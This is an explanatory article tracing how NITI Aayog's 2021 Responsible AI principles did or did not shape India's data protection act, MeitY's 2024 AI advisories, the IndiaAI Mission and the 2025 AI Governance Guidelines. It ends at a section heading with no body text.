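# The influence of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers on later Indian AI governance

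## What did NITI Aayog propose in 2021?

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the Indian government's policy think tank. In 2021 it published the *Approach Document for India*, two papers on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Part 1, "Principles for Responsible AI", came out in February and set out seven principles. Part 2, "Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI", followed in August and proposed ways to put them into practice. India then had no general AI law or overarching guidance on AI, and NITI Aayog wanted to provide the guidance.

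Neither paper is legally binding. Legal duties in India come from legislatures, courts, and ministries and regulators acting under statutes, while NITI Aayog can only study, convene and recommend. A company could have ignored all seven principles in 2021 without breaking the law, unless an existing statute already required the same thing. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is better placed to turn advice into obligations. *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described MeitY as stepping up to be the lead agency for AI. The practical effect of the 2021 papers therefore depended on whether MeitY, another ministry or a regulator of a single industry, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking, chose to act on them.

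### From "AI for All" to seven principles

The 2021 papers grew out of the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which NITI Aayog published in June 2018 after the finance minister asked for it in that year's budget speech. The strategy, whose slogan was "AI for All", was mostly about growth and adoption. It named five sectors where government should lead (health, education, agriculture, smart cities and mobility) and made recommendations on research, skills, adoption and guidelines for responsible AI. NITI Aayog developed the recommendations on responsible AI into the 2021 papers.

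The drafting took more than a year. According to *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020), the World Economic Forum's technology centre in India organised a workshop in December 2019, and NITI Aayog presented the resulting draft to AI ethics experts from around the world on 21 July 2020 before opening it to public comment. The draft, a slide deck titled *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), already listed all seven principles under their final names.

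NITI Aayog based its principles on cases where AI had failed. Part 1 describes an Amazon recruitment tool that rated men above women because past applicants had mostly been men, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, where the developer, operator and safety driver could each blame the others. From cases like these it draws seven "systems considerations", including opaque decisions, bias, wrongful exclusion from benefits and unclear liability. It also raises two wider concerns, job losses and malicious profiling.

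The proposals cover "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks that would ordinarily need a domain expert. NITI Aayog explicitly excluded artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It was writing before general-purpose chatbots reached the public, so most of its examples are systems that score, classify or recognise people.

| Principle | What Part 1 asks for |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Deploy the system as intended and monitor it throughout its life. Have grievance redress, care and compensation ready in case of unexpected harm. |
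| Equality | Treat people alike when their circumstances are alike in the ways that matter to the decision. |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Do not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, or unfairly exclude people from services. Give anyone who receives an adverse decision an affordable and accessible way to complain. |
| Privacy and security | Protect the data used for training and restrict access to authorised people. |
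| Transparency | Record how the system works and open it to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible". |
| Accountability | Assess risks and impacts on users, set up an audit process (internal, and external if required) and create a route for complaints. |
| Positive human values | Promote such values and do not disturb social harmony between communities. |

The seven principles vary considerably in how much they require. The accountability principle lists procedures that an auditor could check, and three of the seven principles call for grievance redress. The equality principle sets a clear standard but no procedure. The seventh principle has neither a clear standard nor a procedure, so it is hard to see how a developer would show compliance.

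An appendix to Part 1 fills some of the gaps with a self-assessment guide, also voluntary, that covers a project from scoping to monitoring after launch. Under the guide, developers should calculate error rates separately for different population groups, let people contest high-stakes decisions before a human, and write terms of use that allow researchers to probe the system.

### The constitutional argument

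Plenty of governments and companies had published AI principles by 2021. NITI Aayog's distinctive step was to derive its own from the Indian Constitution, by way of a doctrine called constitutional morality. Under this doctrine, the values of the Constitution prevail over prevailing social attitudes when the two conflict, which protects minorities from majority opinion. NITI Aayog credits the doctrine to the Supreme Court in *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, both cases about the criminalisation of gay sex. (*Naz Foundation* was in fact a Delhi High Court ruling.)

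Part 1 then matches the risks of AI to particular articles:

- Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, which lines up with the equality principle.
- Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination. The non-discrimination principle repeats, almost word for word, the paper's own summary of them: religion, race, caste, sex, descent, and place of birth or residence.
- Article 21 protects life and liberty. Courts have read into it a right to privacy and a right to healthcare.
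- Article 38 directs the State to reduce inequalities of income, status and opportunity.

For transparency and accountability NITI Aayog cites no article and relies on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution as a whole.

Grounding the principles in the Constitution gives them more weight than a list of corporate values would have, at least for government systems. A welfare department that excludes people arbitrarily already risks violating Article 14, regardless of what NITI Aayog recommends. The argument is weaker for private companies, because fundamental rights mainly bind the State, and Article 38 is a directive that courts cannot enforce. The seventh principle, that AI should not disturb "social harmony", is in some tension with constitutional morality. Constitutional morality exists to protect unpopular minorities from majority sentiment, but majorities can use the phrase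 "social harmony" against them.

### How Part 2 would have worked

Part 2 bases its proposals on the principle that "the greater the potential for harm, the more stringent the requirements". It recommends that anyone assessing harm consider the whole arrangement, including the people who design and operate the system, and count both direct and indirect effects.

NITI Aayog says the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible AI practices mandatory when a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm. When the risk is low, it says self-regulation and awareness campaigns may be enough, though self-regulation may need supporting structures for transparency, accountability and complaints. For systems whose risks are not yet understood, it recommends controlled deployments and policy sandboxes, in which developers test products under relaxed rules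 while the regulator watches.

NITI Aayog wanted existing sectoral regulators to do most of the supervising and to keep charge of AI in their own fields "for the time being", since a new layer of rules could produce conflicting guidance and extra compliance costs. Some regulators had already begun. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which oversees the stock market, told brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report their use of AI.

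New legislation comes late in the sequence, once AI uses in regulated or high-risk areas have matured. Part 2 gives the example of evidence law, whose provisions on electronic evidence did not seem to cover the output of biometric or predictive-policing algorithms. Parliament might therefore have to amend those provisions or write new ones.

Part 1 gives three reasons for this order: regulation has historically lagged behind technology, the risks of AI were still poorly understood, and much existing law already applied. For example, an anti-discrimination law that does not specify how a decision must be made covers decisions by software as well as by clerks. NITI Aayog conceded that simply applying old laws might not be appropriate and that some aspects of algorithmic decisions could need new protections. Though brief, this concession is important because the argument from existing law works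 only where a suitable law exists, and India has no comprehensive anti-discrimination statute for private employers and lenders.

Public procurement offered a faster way to promote responsible AI, since the government can set conditions for its suppliers without passing a law. Private firms had helped develop most of the AI systems the government was using. NITI Aayog argued that firms would adopt responsible AI practices to win contracts if tenders required them. It also wanted procurement documents to specify who is liable when a system violates the principles.

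NITI Aayog proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology to advise ministries, states and regulators across the whole digital sector, write model tender documents and keep policies consistent. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, representatives of civil society and industry, and specialists in the environment, national security and cybersecurity. The Council was modelled on advisory bodies in the United Kingdom and Singapore and, like them, would have had no enforcement powers. Part 2 does not specify exactly which uses count as high-risk, and gives the Council the job of identifying them in consultation with sectoral authorities.

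Suppose a state government wants software to decide which households qualify for subsidised food. A wrong refusal would deny a poor family something the State owes it, so the system would belong at the strict end of the scheme. The tender would require responsible AI practices and specify who is liable. An expert committee might review the project, and the developer would test whether migrant workers, for example, face more wrongful refusals than others. A refused family could take its case to a human official. If the department could not predict the error rate, it would start with a closely monitored pilot in one district.

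Under the proposal, the level of duty depends on how an AI system is used, whatever the underlying technology. For example, an online shop whose chatbot recommends shoes would regulate itself and offer a way to complain, while ordinary consumer law continued to apply, because a bad recommendation does the customer little harm. If the same chatbot started deciding who may buy on credit, the stakes would rise and a financial regulator might take an interest.

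Part 1 describes one real system that resembles the first case. India's National Health Authority uses AI to flag suspicious claims under its public health insurance scheme. A flag delays payment to the hospital until investigators resolve the queries, but it never stops a patient's treatment. The tender reserved 8% of the marks for a bidder's ability to reduce false alarms and handle errors.

### What changed after public comment

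In August 2020 Mohandas, Basu and Tandon responded to the first draft in *Comments on the Working Document*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. They praised the draft as the first policy document of its kind to invoke the Constitution and fundamental rights. They objected mostly to omissions, saying it did not address how to hold private companies accountable, even when they perform public functions under contract, or explain where ethics committees would fit into India's bureaucracy. They also wanted the government to consider a moratorium on uses with high potential for harm and unpredictable effects, including in policing and the courts.

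Some of the Centre's comments appear to have influenced the final Part 1. The draft based its principles on ensuring that AI "is used beneficially". Mohandas and colleagues wrote that AI systems must be designed "to enable fundamental rights", and the final version includes an underlying principle of designing AI "in a manner that enables fundamental rights". They also complained that the draft confused the users of a system, such as police officers, with the people it affects. Where the draft was concerned with whether "users" can understand a decision, the final text refers to "relevant stakeholders" and specifies that these include people affected by it. NITI Aayog does not credit the Centre for either change, so this inference rests on timing and wording. The final version does not include the moratorium in any form.

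Part 2 went through a similar process, and its final text was softer than the draft. The draft, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was open for comment until 15 January 2021. It proposed ethical committees for public procurement that would recommend whether to approve each system and ensure that whistleblowers were protected. The final text turns the committees into an advisory mechanism that agencies "may" set up, drops the whistleblower clause, and replaces "Enforcement" in the title with "Operationalizing". *Going beyond hashtags*, by the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, had asked for stricter rules, with robust regulation of the private sector and restrictions on certain uses.

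### A trial run at the airport

NITI Aayog tried out its principles once, on facial recognition. *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a discussion paper written with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, applied each principle to Digi Yatra, a voluntary scheme that verifies air passengers by their faces.

The exercise produced quite specific criticism. Digi Yatra's policy promised to delete facial data 24 hours after departure, but it also allowed changes to the deletion settings for security reasons and let the scheme share passenger data with any government agency. NITI Aayog wanted an ethics committee to define the exceptions, and said that any sharing had to pass the Supreme Court's tests for intrusions on privacy. Under equality, it objected to a "head of the family" giving consent for a spouse or parents. Under accountability, it found a complaints channel aimed at airlines and travel agents,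 and asked for a proper grievance process with a right of appeal. It also called for a data protection law that would restrain state agencies, including the police, as well as companies. (Parliament passed a general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, the following year.)

Applying the principles closely can produce concrete demands, but that doesn't mean anyone had to meet them. The comment period ran until 30 November 2022, and Biometric Update's *Stalking-horse report on facial recognition in Indian airports draws arrows* reported that Digi Yatra began operating at three airports the next month, while critics were calling the paper incomplete. NITI Aayog later distanced itself from the work. The white-paper version, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), carries a notice that NITI Aayog is not responsible for its findings and that responsibility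 "completely rests" with Vidhi.

### Telling influence from resemblance

Later Indian policy documents have much in common with the 2021 papers. Four kinds of evidence can help determine whether the papers influenced them.

The most direct evidence of influence is a later document that cites the papers and states what it takes from them. A passing mention shows only that the document's drafters knew the papers existed.

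Shared wording is the next kind of evidence, and it is stronger when the phrase is unusual. The word "transparency" appearing in two documents is almost no evidence of influence, but the change to "enables fundamental rights" is decent evidence that NITI Aayog read its critics.

People who worked on both the 2021 papers and later AI governance could have carried ideas from one to the other. CeRAI, an AI research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, states on its *Responsible AI policy* page that Balaraman Ravindran and his team there contributed to both papers. NITI Aayog also thanks MeitY and the Reserve Bank of India for their input, so both institutions knew the papers as contributors. These connections make influence plausible but do not show that it happened.

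A shared mechanism is the hardest evidence of influence to interpret, because NITI Aayog and the later policy may both have borrowed it from a third document. For example, NITI Aayog ties duties to risk, a rule that an appendix to Part 2 attributes to Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The European Commission also proposed a risk-based AI law in April 2021. A later Indian document with the same rule could have taken it from any of the three.

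A later Indian text that calls for safe, fair, transparent and accountable AI may not have drawn on NITI Aayog's principles at all, because similar ones were already available internationally. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles covering inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. India is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, which endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's the same year. NITI Aayog also said in its 2020 draft that it wanted its list to be compatible with international standards. A body modelled on the Council for Ethics and Technology, or a duty to arrange compensation before anything goes wrong, would be much harder to trace to the OECD.

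## Did the principles shape the data protection act, the 2024 advisories and the IndiaAI Mission?

MeitY steered the data protection bill, wrote the advisories and runs the IndiaAI Mission, so NITI Aayog could shape these measures only by persuading another part of government. The 2021 papers are not mentioned in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act), the advisory of 1 March 2024 or the Cabinet's announcement of the Mission. The omission means little for the Act, since statutes rarely cite policy papers. Any case for influence has to rest on overlaps in wording, people and mechanisms.

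### A data protection law already on its way

The 2021 papers relied on a data protection law that others were drafting. In Part 2, NITI Aayog listed the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019 among the regulations affecting AI. It pointed to the bill's provisions for an "AI sandbox" and for a Data Protection Authority to prevent misuse of data. Parliament never passed that bill, and the DPDP Act has no sandbox.

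The Act dates back to August 2017, when the Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy* that privacy is a fundamental right. The government had just appointed a committee under a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, to design a data protection law, and the committee delivered a draft bill in July 2018. KPMG's *Decoding the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) traces the bill from that draft through the versions of 2019 and 2021, which the government scrapped, to a new bill in 2022 and the final one in August 2023. After years of delay, the final bill cleared both houses and received the President's assent in just over a week, as Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna (2023) recount in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*.

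The Act's vocabulary supports the same conclusion. The Act calls an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and the person the data is about a "data principal". These unusual terms come from the Srikrishna committee.

A summary of the Act on TaxTMI, an Indian tax and law site, lists seven principles, the same number as NITI Aayog's, but the match is a coincidence. The summary's list includes lawful and transparent use, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy and storage limitation. These are standard data protection principles, close to those in the European Union's data protection regulation. None of the seven corresponds to NITI Aayog's principles of equality, inclusivity and positive human values.

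### What the Act does for AI

The Act regulates AI only indirectly. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), the official text, defines "processing" as any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, which is broad enough to cover both training a model on people's records and using it to assess them.

Organisations need consent unless the Act lists their purpose as a legitimate use. Consent must be specific and informed, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that also requests access to the user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the service does not need them. By the same reasoning, a clinic that collected patient records for treatment would probably need fresh consent to train a commercial model on those records.

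The provision closest to NITI Aayog's concerns requires an organisation to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent when it is likely to use the data to make a decision that affects someone. This would help a loan applicant whose file contains another person's default, but not one whose file is correct and whom a model scores lower because past lenders discriminated against people like her. The duty covers the data that goes into a decision, while NITI Aayog's equality and non-discrimination principles are about the decision itself.

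The government can also designate "significant data fiduciaries", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to people's rights. These organisations must appoint a data protection officer in India, hire an independent auditor and carry out periodic impact assessments. The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 also require them to check that their algorithmic software is not likely to endanger people's rights. These extra duties resemble Part 2's rule that duties should be stricter where the potential for harm is greater. However, the category cannot have come from Part 2, because the Srikrishna draft already included it in 2018. The Act also grades organisations, whereas Part 2 grades uses of AI.

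The Act gives people no right to an explanation or human review of an automated decision. A person can ask an organisation for a summary of her data and how it processes them, and for the names of the other organisations that received them. This right applies only where she consented to the use of her data or volunteered them.

That limit matters most for public services. The Act does not require a state welfare department to get consent if its software for allocating subsidised food uses an official database that the central government has approved for the purpose. The department must still keep the data accurate, and a family that is refused food could complain about mishandled data, first to the department and then to the new Data Protection Board. But the family could not use the Act to demand a summary of the data or the reason for the refusal. Part 1's advice on human review therefore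 remains voluntary.

### The exemptions

Three exemptions are especially important for AI:

- The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone had a legal duty to publish. A developer may therefore collect what a blogger writes about herself. If a friend posted the same details without her involvement, the exemption would not apply, and software that copies web pages in bulk cannot easily tell the two apart.
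- Research and statistical work is exempt if it follows prescribed standards and nobody uses the data to take a decision about a particular person. The Act does not specify whether training a commercial model counts as research.
- The central government can exempt any state agency entirely on grounds such as national security or public order. Processing to prevent, detect or investigate offences escapes most of the duties, although the duty to keep data secure remains.

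The government may also exempt start-ups and other chosen organisations from several duties, including the duty to ensure accuracy. A lending start-up could then score applicants using data that the Act did not require it to check.

The exemption for state agencies is the best available test of NITI Aayog's influence on the Act. In its 2022 paper on facial recognition, NITI Aayog had asked for a law that would restrain these agencies. Less than a year later, Parliament passed the Act, which lets the government exempt them.

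Most of the Act is not yet in force. According to India Code, the provisions setting up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025, and registration of consent managers, who handle consent on people's behalf, followed a year later. The main duties, the individual rights and the penalties take effect on 13 May 2027, eighteen months after the first provisions. The 2025 Rules follow the same stages. The privacy protection that NITI Aayog expected in 2021 will therefore take effect about six years after its papers, through a process that began before they were published.

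### The two advisories of March 2024

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, MeitY asked online platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI to Indian users. It followed an advisory on deepfakes in December 2023 and a public row over Google's chatbot Gemini. Sinha (2024) recounts in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, had called Gemini's answer to the question "Is Modi a fascist?" a direct violation of Indian law.

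MeitY's advisory *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) required platforms to get "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" models, software and algorithms, and to label them with a warning that the output might be wrong. MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
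|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable AI | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Unlawful content | Platforms must not let users share content that breaks the IT Act or IT Rules | Extended to other laws in force |
| Bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Platforms must not permit them | Unchanged |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | Permanent label or identifier | Kept, with changes to what it must identify |

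Accounts conflict on whether the revised advisory's deepfake clause still calls for an identifier that reveals the "first originator". Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists the first originator among those the identifier should reveal, as in the 1 March advisory. Best of AI's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that MeitY dropped this requirement. It also reports that MeitY had not published the new text online, which may explain the disagreement.

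The legal basis for the permission requirement was weak. MeitY presented the advisory as a reminder of duties under the Information Technology Act 2000 and the IT Rules of 2021. Platforms must follow those rules to keep their "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what users post. The rules required platforms to make reasonable efforts against unlawful content, but not to seek approval for software. Sinha pointed out that the advisory cited no power to demand prior approval and that no law defined "undertested" or "unreliable". MeitY still asked for compliance "with immediate effect" and warned of prosecution for breaches of the underlying law, so a cautious company could easily have read the advisory as an order.

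Developers objected at once, and start-ups complained that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approvals. Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term* (2024) reported that one critic had called the advisory India's "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi defied. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024).

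The ministers responded by narrowing the advisory's scope without changing its text. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote that it was aimed at "significant" platforms and would not apply to start-ups. The Wire (2024) reported that he called permission an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. It also reported that the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the advisory was not a "regulatory framework" and would not apply to platforms in healthcare or agriculture. The insurance argument is hard to follow, because MeitY identified no law under which its permission would shield a company from a lawsuit. Sinha also asked why start-ups should be denied the insurance if it was worth having.

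The replacement advisory removed the permission requirement but did not settle who had to comply. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) notes that MeitY did not write the ministers' exemptions into it. The law firm considered the revised advisory non-binding because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the IT Act. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* raised similar doubts and observed that companies still had no standard for what counted as "unreliable".

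### Does prior permission fit Part 2?

Part 2 gives some support to checking models before release. NITI Aayog recommended sandboxes and controlled deployments where risks are unclear, as the risks of generative AI were in early 2024. A permission scheme that admitted new models to a limited trial, with published criteria and a regulator monitoring the results, would have been consistent with that advice.

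The scheme of 1 March had no criteria, procedure or deadline for a decision. Whether a company needed permission also depended on how well it had tested its model, regardless of the model's purpose. An experimental chatbot recommending shoes needed permission, while a thoroughly tested system for refusing loans did not. Part 2's graded approach would have put the stricter duties on the loan system. The exemptions made the mismatch worse, because Vaishnaw placed healthcare, where a wrong answer can injure someone, outside the advisory.

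The version of 15 March was closer to Part 2, since it relied on disclosure and left companies to do their own checking, but this does not show that anyone at MeitY consulted the 2021 papers. AZB & Partners presumed that industry concerns prompted the change, and the timing supports this. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. Sinha, writing before the reversal, compared the earlier advisory to a badly drafted encryption policy that the government had withdrawn within a month in 2015.

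The phrase "any bias or discrimination" is too common to show that NITI Aayog's non-discrimination principle influenced the ban, though the two sound similar. MeitY also didn't define bias or explain how to measure it, whereas NITI Aayog told developers in Part 1's guide to compare error rates between population groups. MeitY cited only its own documents. The March advisory continued the one from December 2023, and a later advisory, described in Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal of Prohibited Content from Platforms*, continued both the December advisory and the 15 March version.

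### The contest to run the national AI programme

The IndiaAI Mission has a longer history with NITI Aayog, which had wanted to run a similar programme. In the 2018 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the job of establishing a national AI programme. By 2019 it was asking for Rs 7,500 crore (75 billion rupees) over three years. Its plan included research centres and a shared cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT.

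MeitY wanted the programme too. Electronics B2B reported that the ministry had opposed NITI Aayog's role several times and had submitted its own Rs 400 crore proposal. In *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, Roychoudhury and Alawadhi blamed a "long-standing tiff" between the two for delaying a national AI centre. Hunt reported in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* that a senior NITI Aayog official denied any tension. The denial is hard to accept, given the rival bids and the committee the government set up in 2019, under its principal scientific adviser, to sort out the overlap.

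MeitY won the right to implement the National AI Mission, and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support, according to *MeitY gets go-ahead to implement National AI Mission*. The handover had begun by September 2020, when the government told Parliament that MeitY was steering the Cabinet note on the national AI strategy (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Unstarred Questions*, 2020). NITI Aayog therefore published its principles some months after losing control of the programme through which it could have funded them. Its planning role still gave it a channel to MeitY, though there is no record of what it communicated.

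### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, six days after MeitY's first advisory of that month. The budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, or about US$1.25 billion at the time. PMIndia's announcement, *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, sets out seven pillars.

| Pillar | What it funds | Closest proposal in Part 2 |
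|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | At least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI | None |
| Innovation Centre | Indian multimodal models and models for critical sectors | Research on tools for Indian languages |
| Datasets Platform | A single point of access to non-personal data | Access to Indian data for research |
| Application Development | AI for problems submitted by ministries and states | None |
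| FutureSkills | University courses, and AI labs in smaller cities | Training in responsible AI, mainly for officials |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | None |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks | Research and tools for responsible AI |

Most of the IndiaAI Mission has more in common with NITI Aayog's earlier spending plan than with its principles. The compute pillar, for example, has much the same purpose as AIRAWAT. It has also grown fastest, reaching 38,000 GPUs by December 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Progress elsewhere looks slower. ThePrint reported that a parliamentary committee reviewing MeitY's 2026–27 budget had found low early spending on the Mission as a whole.

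The Datasets Platform partly addresses a complaint NITI Aayog made in Part 2, that the government collects large amounts of data across Indian society but publishes it as summary statistics. Developers cannot use these to check whether a system fails more often for one group than another. NITI Aayog wanted more detailed data, altered where necessary to protect privacy, so that developers could make their models fairer as well as better. The Cabinet's stated aim for the platform is innovation by start-ups and researchers. Non-personal data could still be used to test fairness if it kept details such as caste, sex and region after identities were removed, but the Cabinet did not commit to this in its announcement.

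Safe & Trusted AI is the Mission's closest pillar to the 2021 papers. Part 2 had argued that private initiative might not produce enough research on responsible AI, and asked the government to support it with funding and fellowships. In October 2024 the Mission selected eight projects, on subjects including bias mitigation, explainable AI, privacy tools and algorithm auditing. These closely match the concerns of the 2021 papers, and the self-assessment checklists resemble the guide in Part 1. But by then AI researchers around the world were working on the same problems, and such checklists were common abroad. The pillar was also a small part of the Mission, with an original allocation of about Rs 20 crore, roughly 0.2% of the budget.

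NITI Aayog's clearest influence on the wording of later policy is the slogan "AI for All", which it used for its 2018 strategy, before the 2021 papers. In December 2024 a MeitY minister told Parliament that the government "emphasizes the concept of 'AI for All'" and linked the phrase to the Prime Minister's vision of democratising technology (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

In January 2025 Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute under the same pillar, organised as a network of research institutions around a central hub. Its work is mainly technical research and testing within a programme that MeitY runs, whereas NITI Aayog's proposed Council for Ethics and Technology would have been an independent policy adviser. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 are a better precedent for it than the Council.

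## How much of the 2021 principles survives in the 2025 Guidelines?

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Like Part 1, they are voluntary and set out seven principles, and they cover most of the subjects that NITI Aayog did. But the Guidelines do not cite the 2021 papers, and their principles come from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. NITI Aayog's influence is easier to see in a draft that MeitY published ten months earlier.

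### The January 2025 draft report

The draft, "AI Governance Guidelines Development", was written by a subcommittee under an advisory group led by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras headed the subcommittee, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by a US–India business forum. Ravindran had contributed to both 2021 papers.

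*MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025) lists the subcommittee's eight principles. Most have a counterpart in both Part 1 and the OECD's list.

| January 2025 draft | Part 1 (2021) | OECD (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety and reliability | Robustness and safety |
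| Privacy and security | Privacy and security | No separate principle |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Human-centred values and "do no harm" | Positive human values | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Inclusivity, in part | Inclusive growth and well-being |
| Digital-by-design governance | None | None |

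The subcommittee aimed to align its recommendations with the work of the OECD, NITI Aayog and NASSCOM, an Indian technology industry body, according to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). This is better evidence of influence than anything in the DPDP Act, the 2024 advisories or the IndiaAI Mission, because it concerns the drafters' intentions.

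It is harder to say how much came from NITI Aayog. "Safety, reliability and robustness" seems to combine NITI Aayog's term with the OECD's. "Privacy and security" matches Part 1 exactly, while "human-centred values" is the OECD's phrase. None of these terms is rare, and some could have come from NASSCOM. Rautray (2025), in *AI Governance Guidelines*, wrote that the recommendations drew largely on the OECD's principles and did not mention NITI Aayog.

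Like Part 1's principle of positive human values, the draft was weakened by vague terms. The Internet Governance Project objected that "human-centred values" and "do no harm" were broad and undefined, and it saw little value in general principles without evidence about specific uses.

Commentators disagreed about how strict the draft was. Rautray saw a harm-based approach that could stifle innovation, and Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought several recommendations might depart from India's usual, looser approach. USISPF called the draft's approach light-touch, which fits the recommendations better. The subcommittee preferred existing laws to new ones and proposed voluntary commitments for industry. It also wanted an AI incident database that would encourage companies to report problems without penalising them.

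### A new list from the Reserve Bank

The draft received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee, again chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final text. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), this committee replaced the eight principles with seven "sutras", which it says it adapted from a report by the Reserve Bank's committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI).

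That report, the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (August 2025), covers only the financial sector. It mentions Part 1 in an overview of Indian policy and lists NITI Aayog's 2021 work in its references. But the committee says that it formulated the sutras itself, and the section that sets them out does not credit NITI Aayog. The committee therefore knew of Part 1, but nothing shows that it used Part 1 to write the sutras, so any influence on the 2025 Guidelines by this route is indirect and unproven.

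The sutras' route into national policy is much clearer. Four of the Reserve Bank committee's eight members also sat on MeitY's drafting committee: Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, Abhishek Singh of MeitY and the lawyer Rahul Matthan. The two committees' reports both describe innovation and risk reduction as "seemingly competing" aims that are really complementary, and they share an identical sentence in the sutra on innovation.

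Similar wording can easily be mistaken for NITI Aayog's influence, as the glossaries show. The Guidelines define transparency as making information available to "relevant stakeholders", the phrase NITI Aayog adopted in 2021 after public comment. But the Reserve Bank's glossary has almost the same definition and attributes it to an international technical standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The phrase probably reached the Guidelines from that standard, through the Reserve Bank's glossary.

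### The principles and the sutras compared

| 2021 principle | Closest sutra | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Adds early warnings and environmental responsibility; omits compensation |
| Equality | Fairness and Equity | Merges with non-discrimination; omits the test of treating people alike when their relevant circumstances are alike |
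| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity | Mentions marginalised communities; complaints move to a separate recommendation |
| Privacy and security | None for privacy; Safety, Resilience and Sustainability for security | Privacy becomes a matter for the DPDP Act and voluntary measures |
| Transparency | Understandable by Design | Explanations for users and regulators replace outside scrutiny and audit |
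| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility depends on function, risk and due diligence; omits the audit process |
| Positive human values | People First, in part | Emphasises human control; omits social harmony |
| None | Trust is the Foundation | New |
| None | Innovation over Restraint | New |

The January draft had already combined equality with non-discrimination, so that merger did not begin with the Reserve Bank.

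MeitY's committee softened some of the Reserve Bank of India's wording when adapting it. Under the Reserve Bank's People First sutra, final authority rests with humans, and citizens should know when they are interacting with AI. The Guidelines' version of the sutra says humans should have final control "as far as possible" and includes no duty to tell people they are interacting with AI.

The accountability sutra changed too. The Reserve Bank's committee made whoever deploys an AI system fully accountable for its decisions, however automated it is. MeitY's committee divided responsibility between developers and deployers according to what each does. This may be fairer to a small company that buys a faulty model, but an injured person will find it harder to know whom to pursue. Part 1 had illustrated this problem with the Uber test car.

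In 2021, NITI Aayog corrected the transparency principle by extending it from users to the people a system affects. The 2025 Guidelines lose that correction, as their principle "Understandable by Design" again refers to "users and regulators". If a welfare department uses software to allocate subsidised food, the user in the ordinary sense is the official, not a family that is refused food, though the family most needs an explanation.

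### Trust in place of the Constitution

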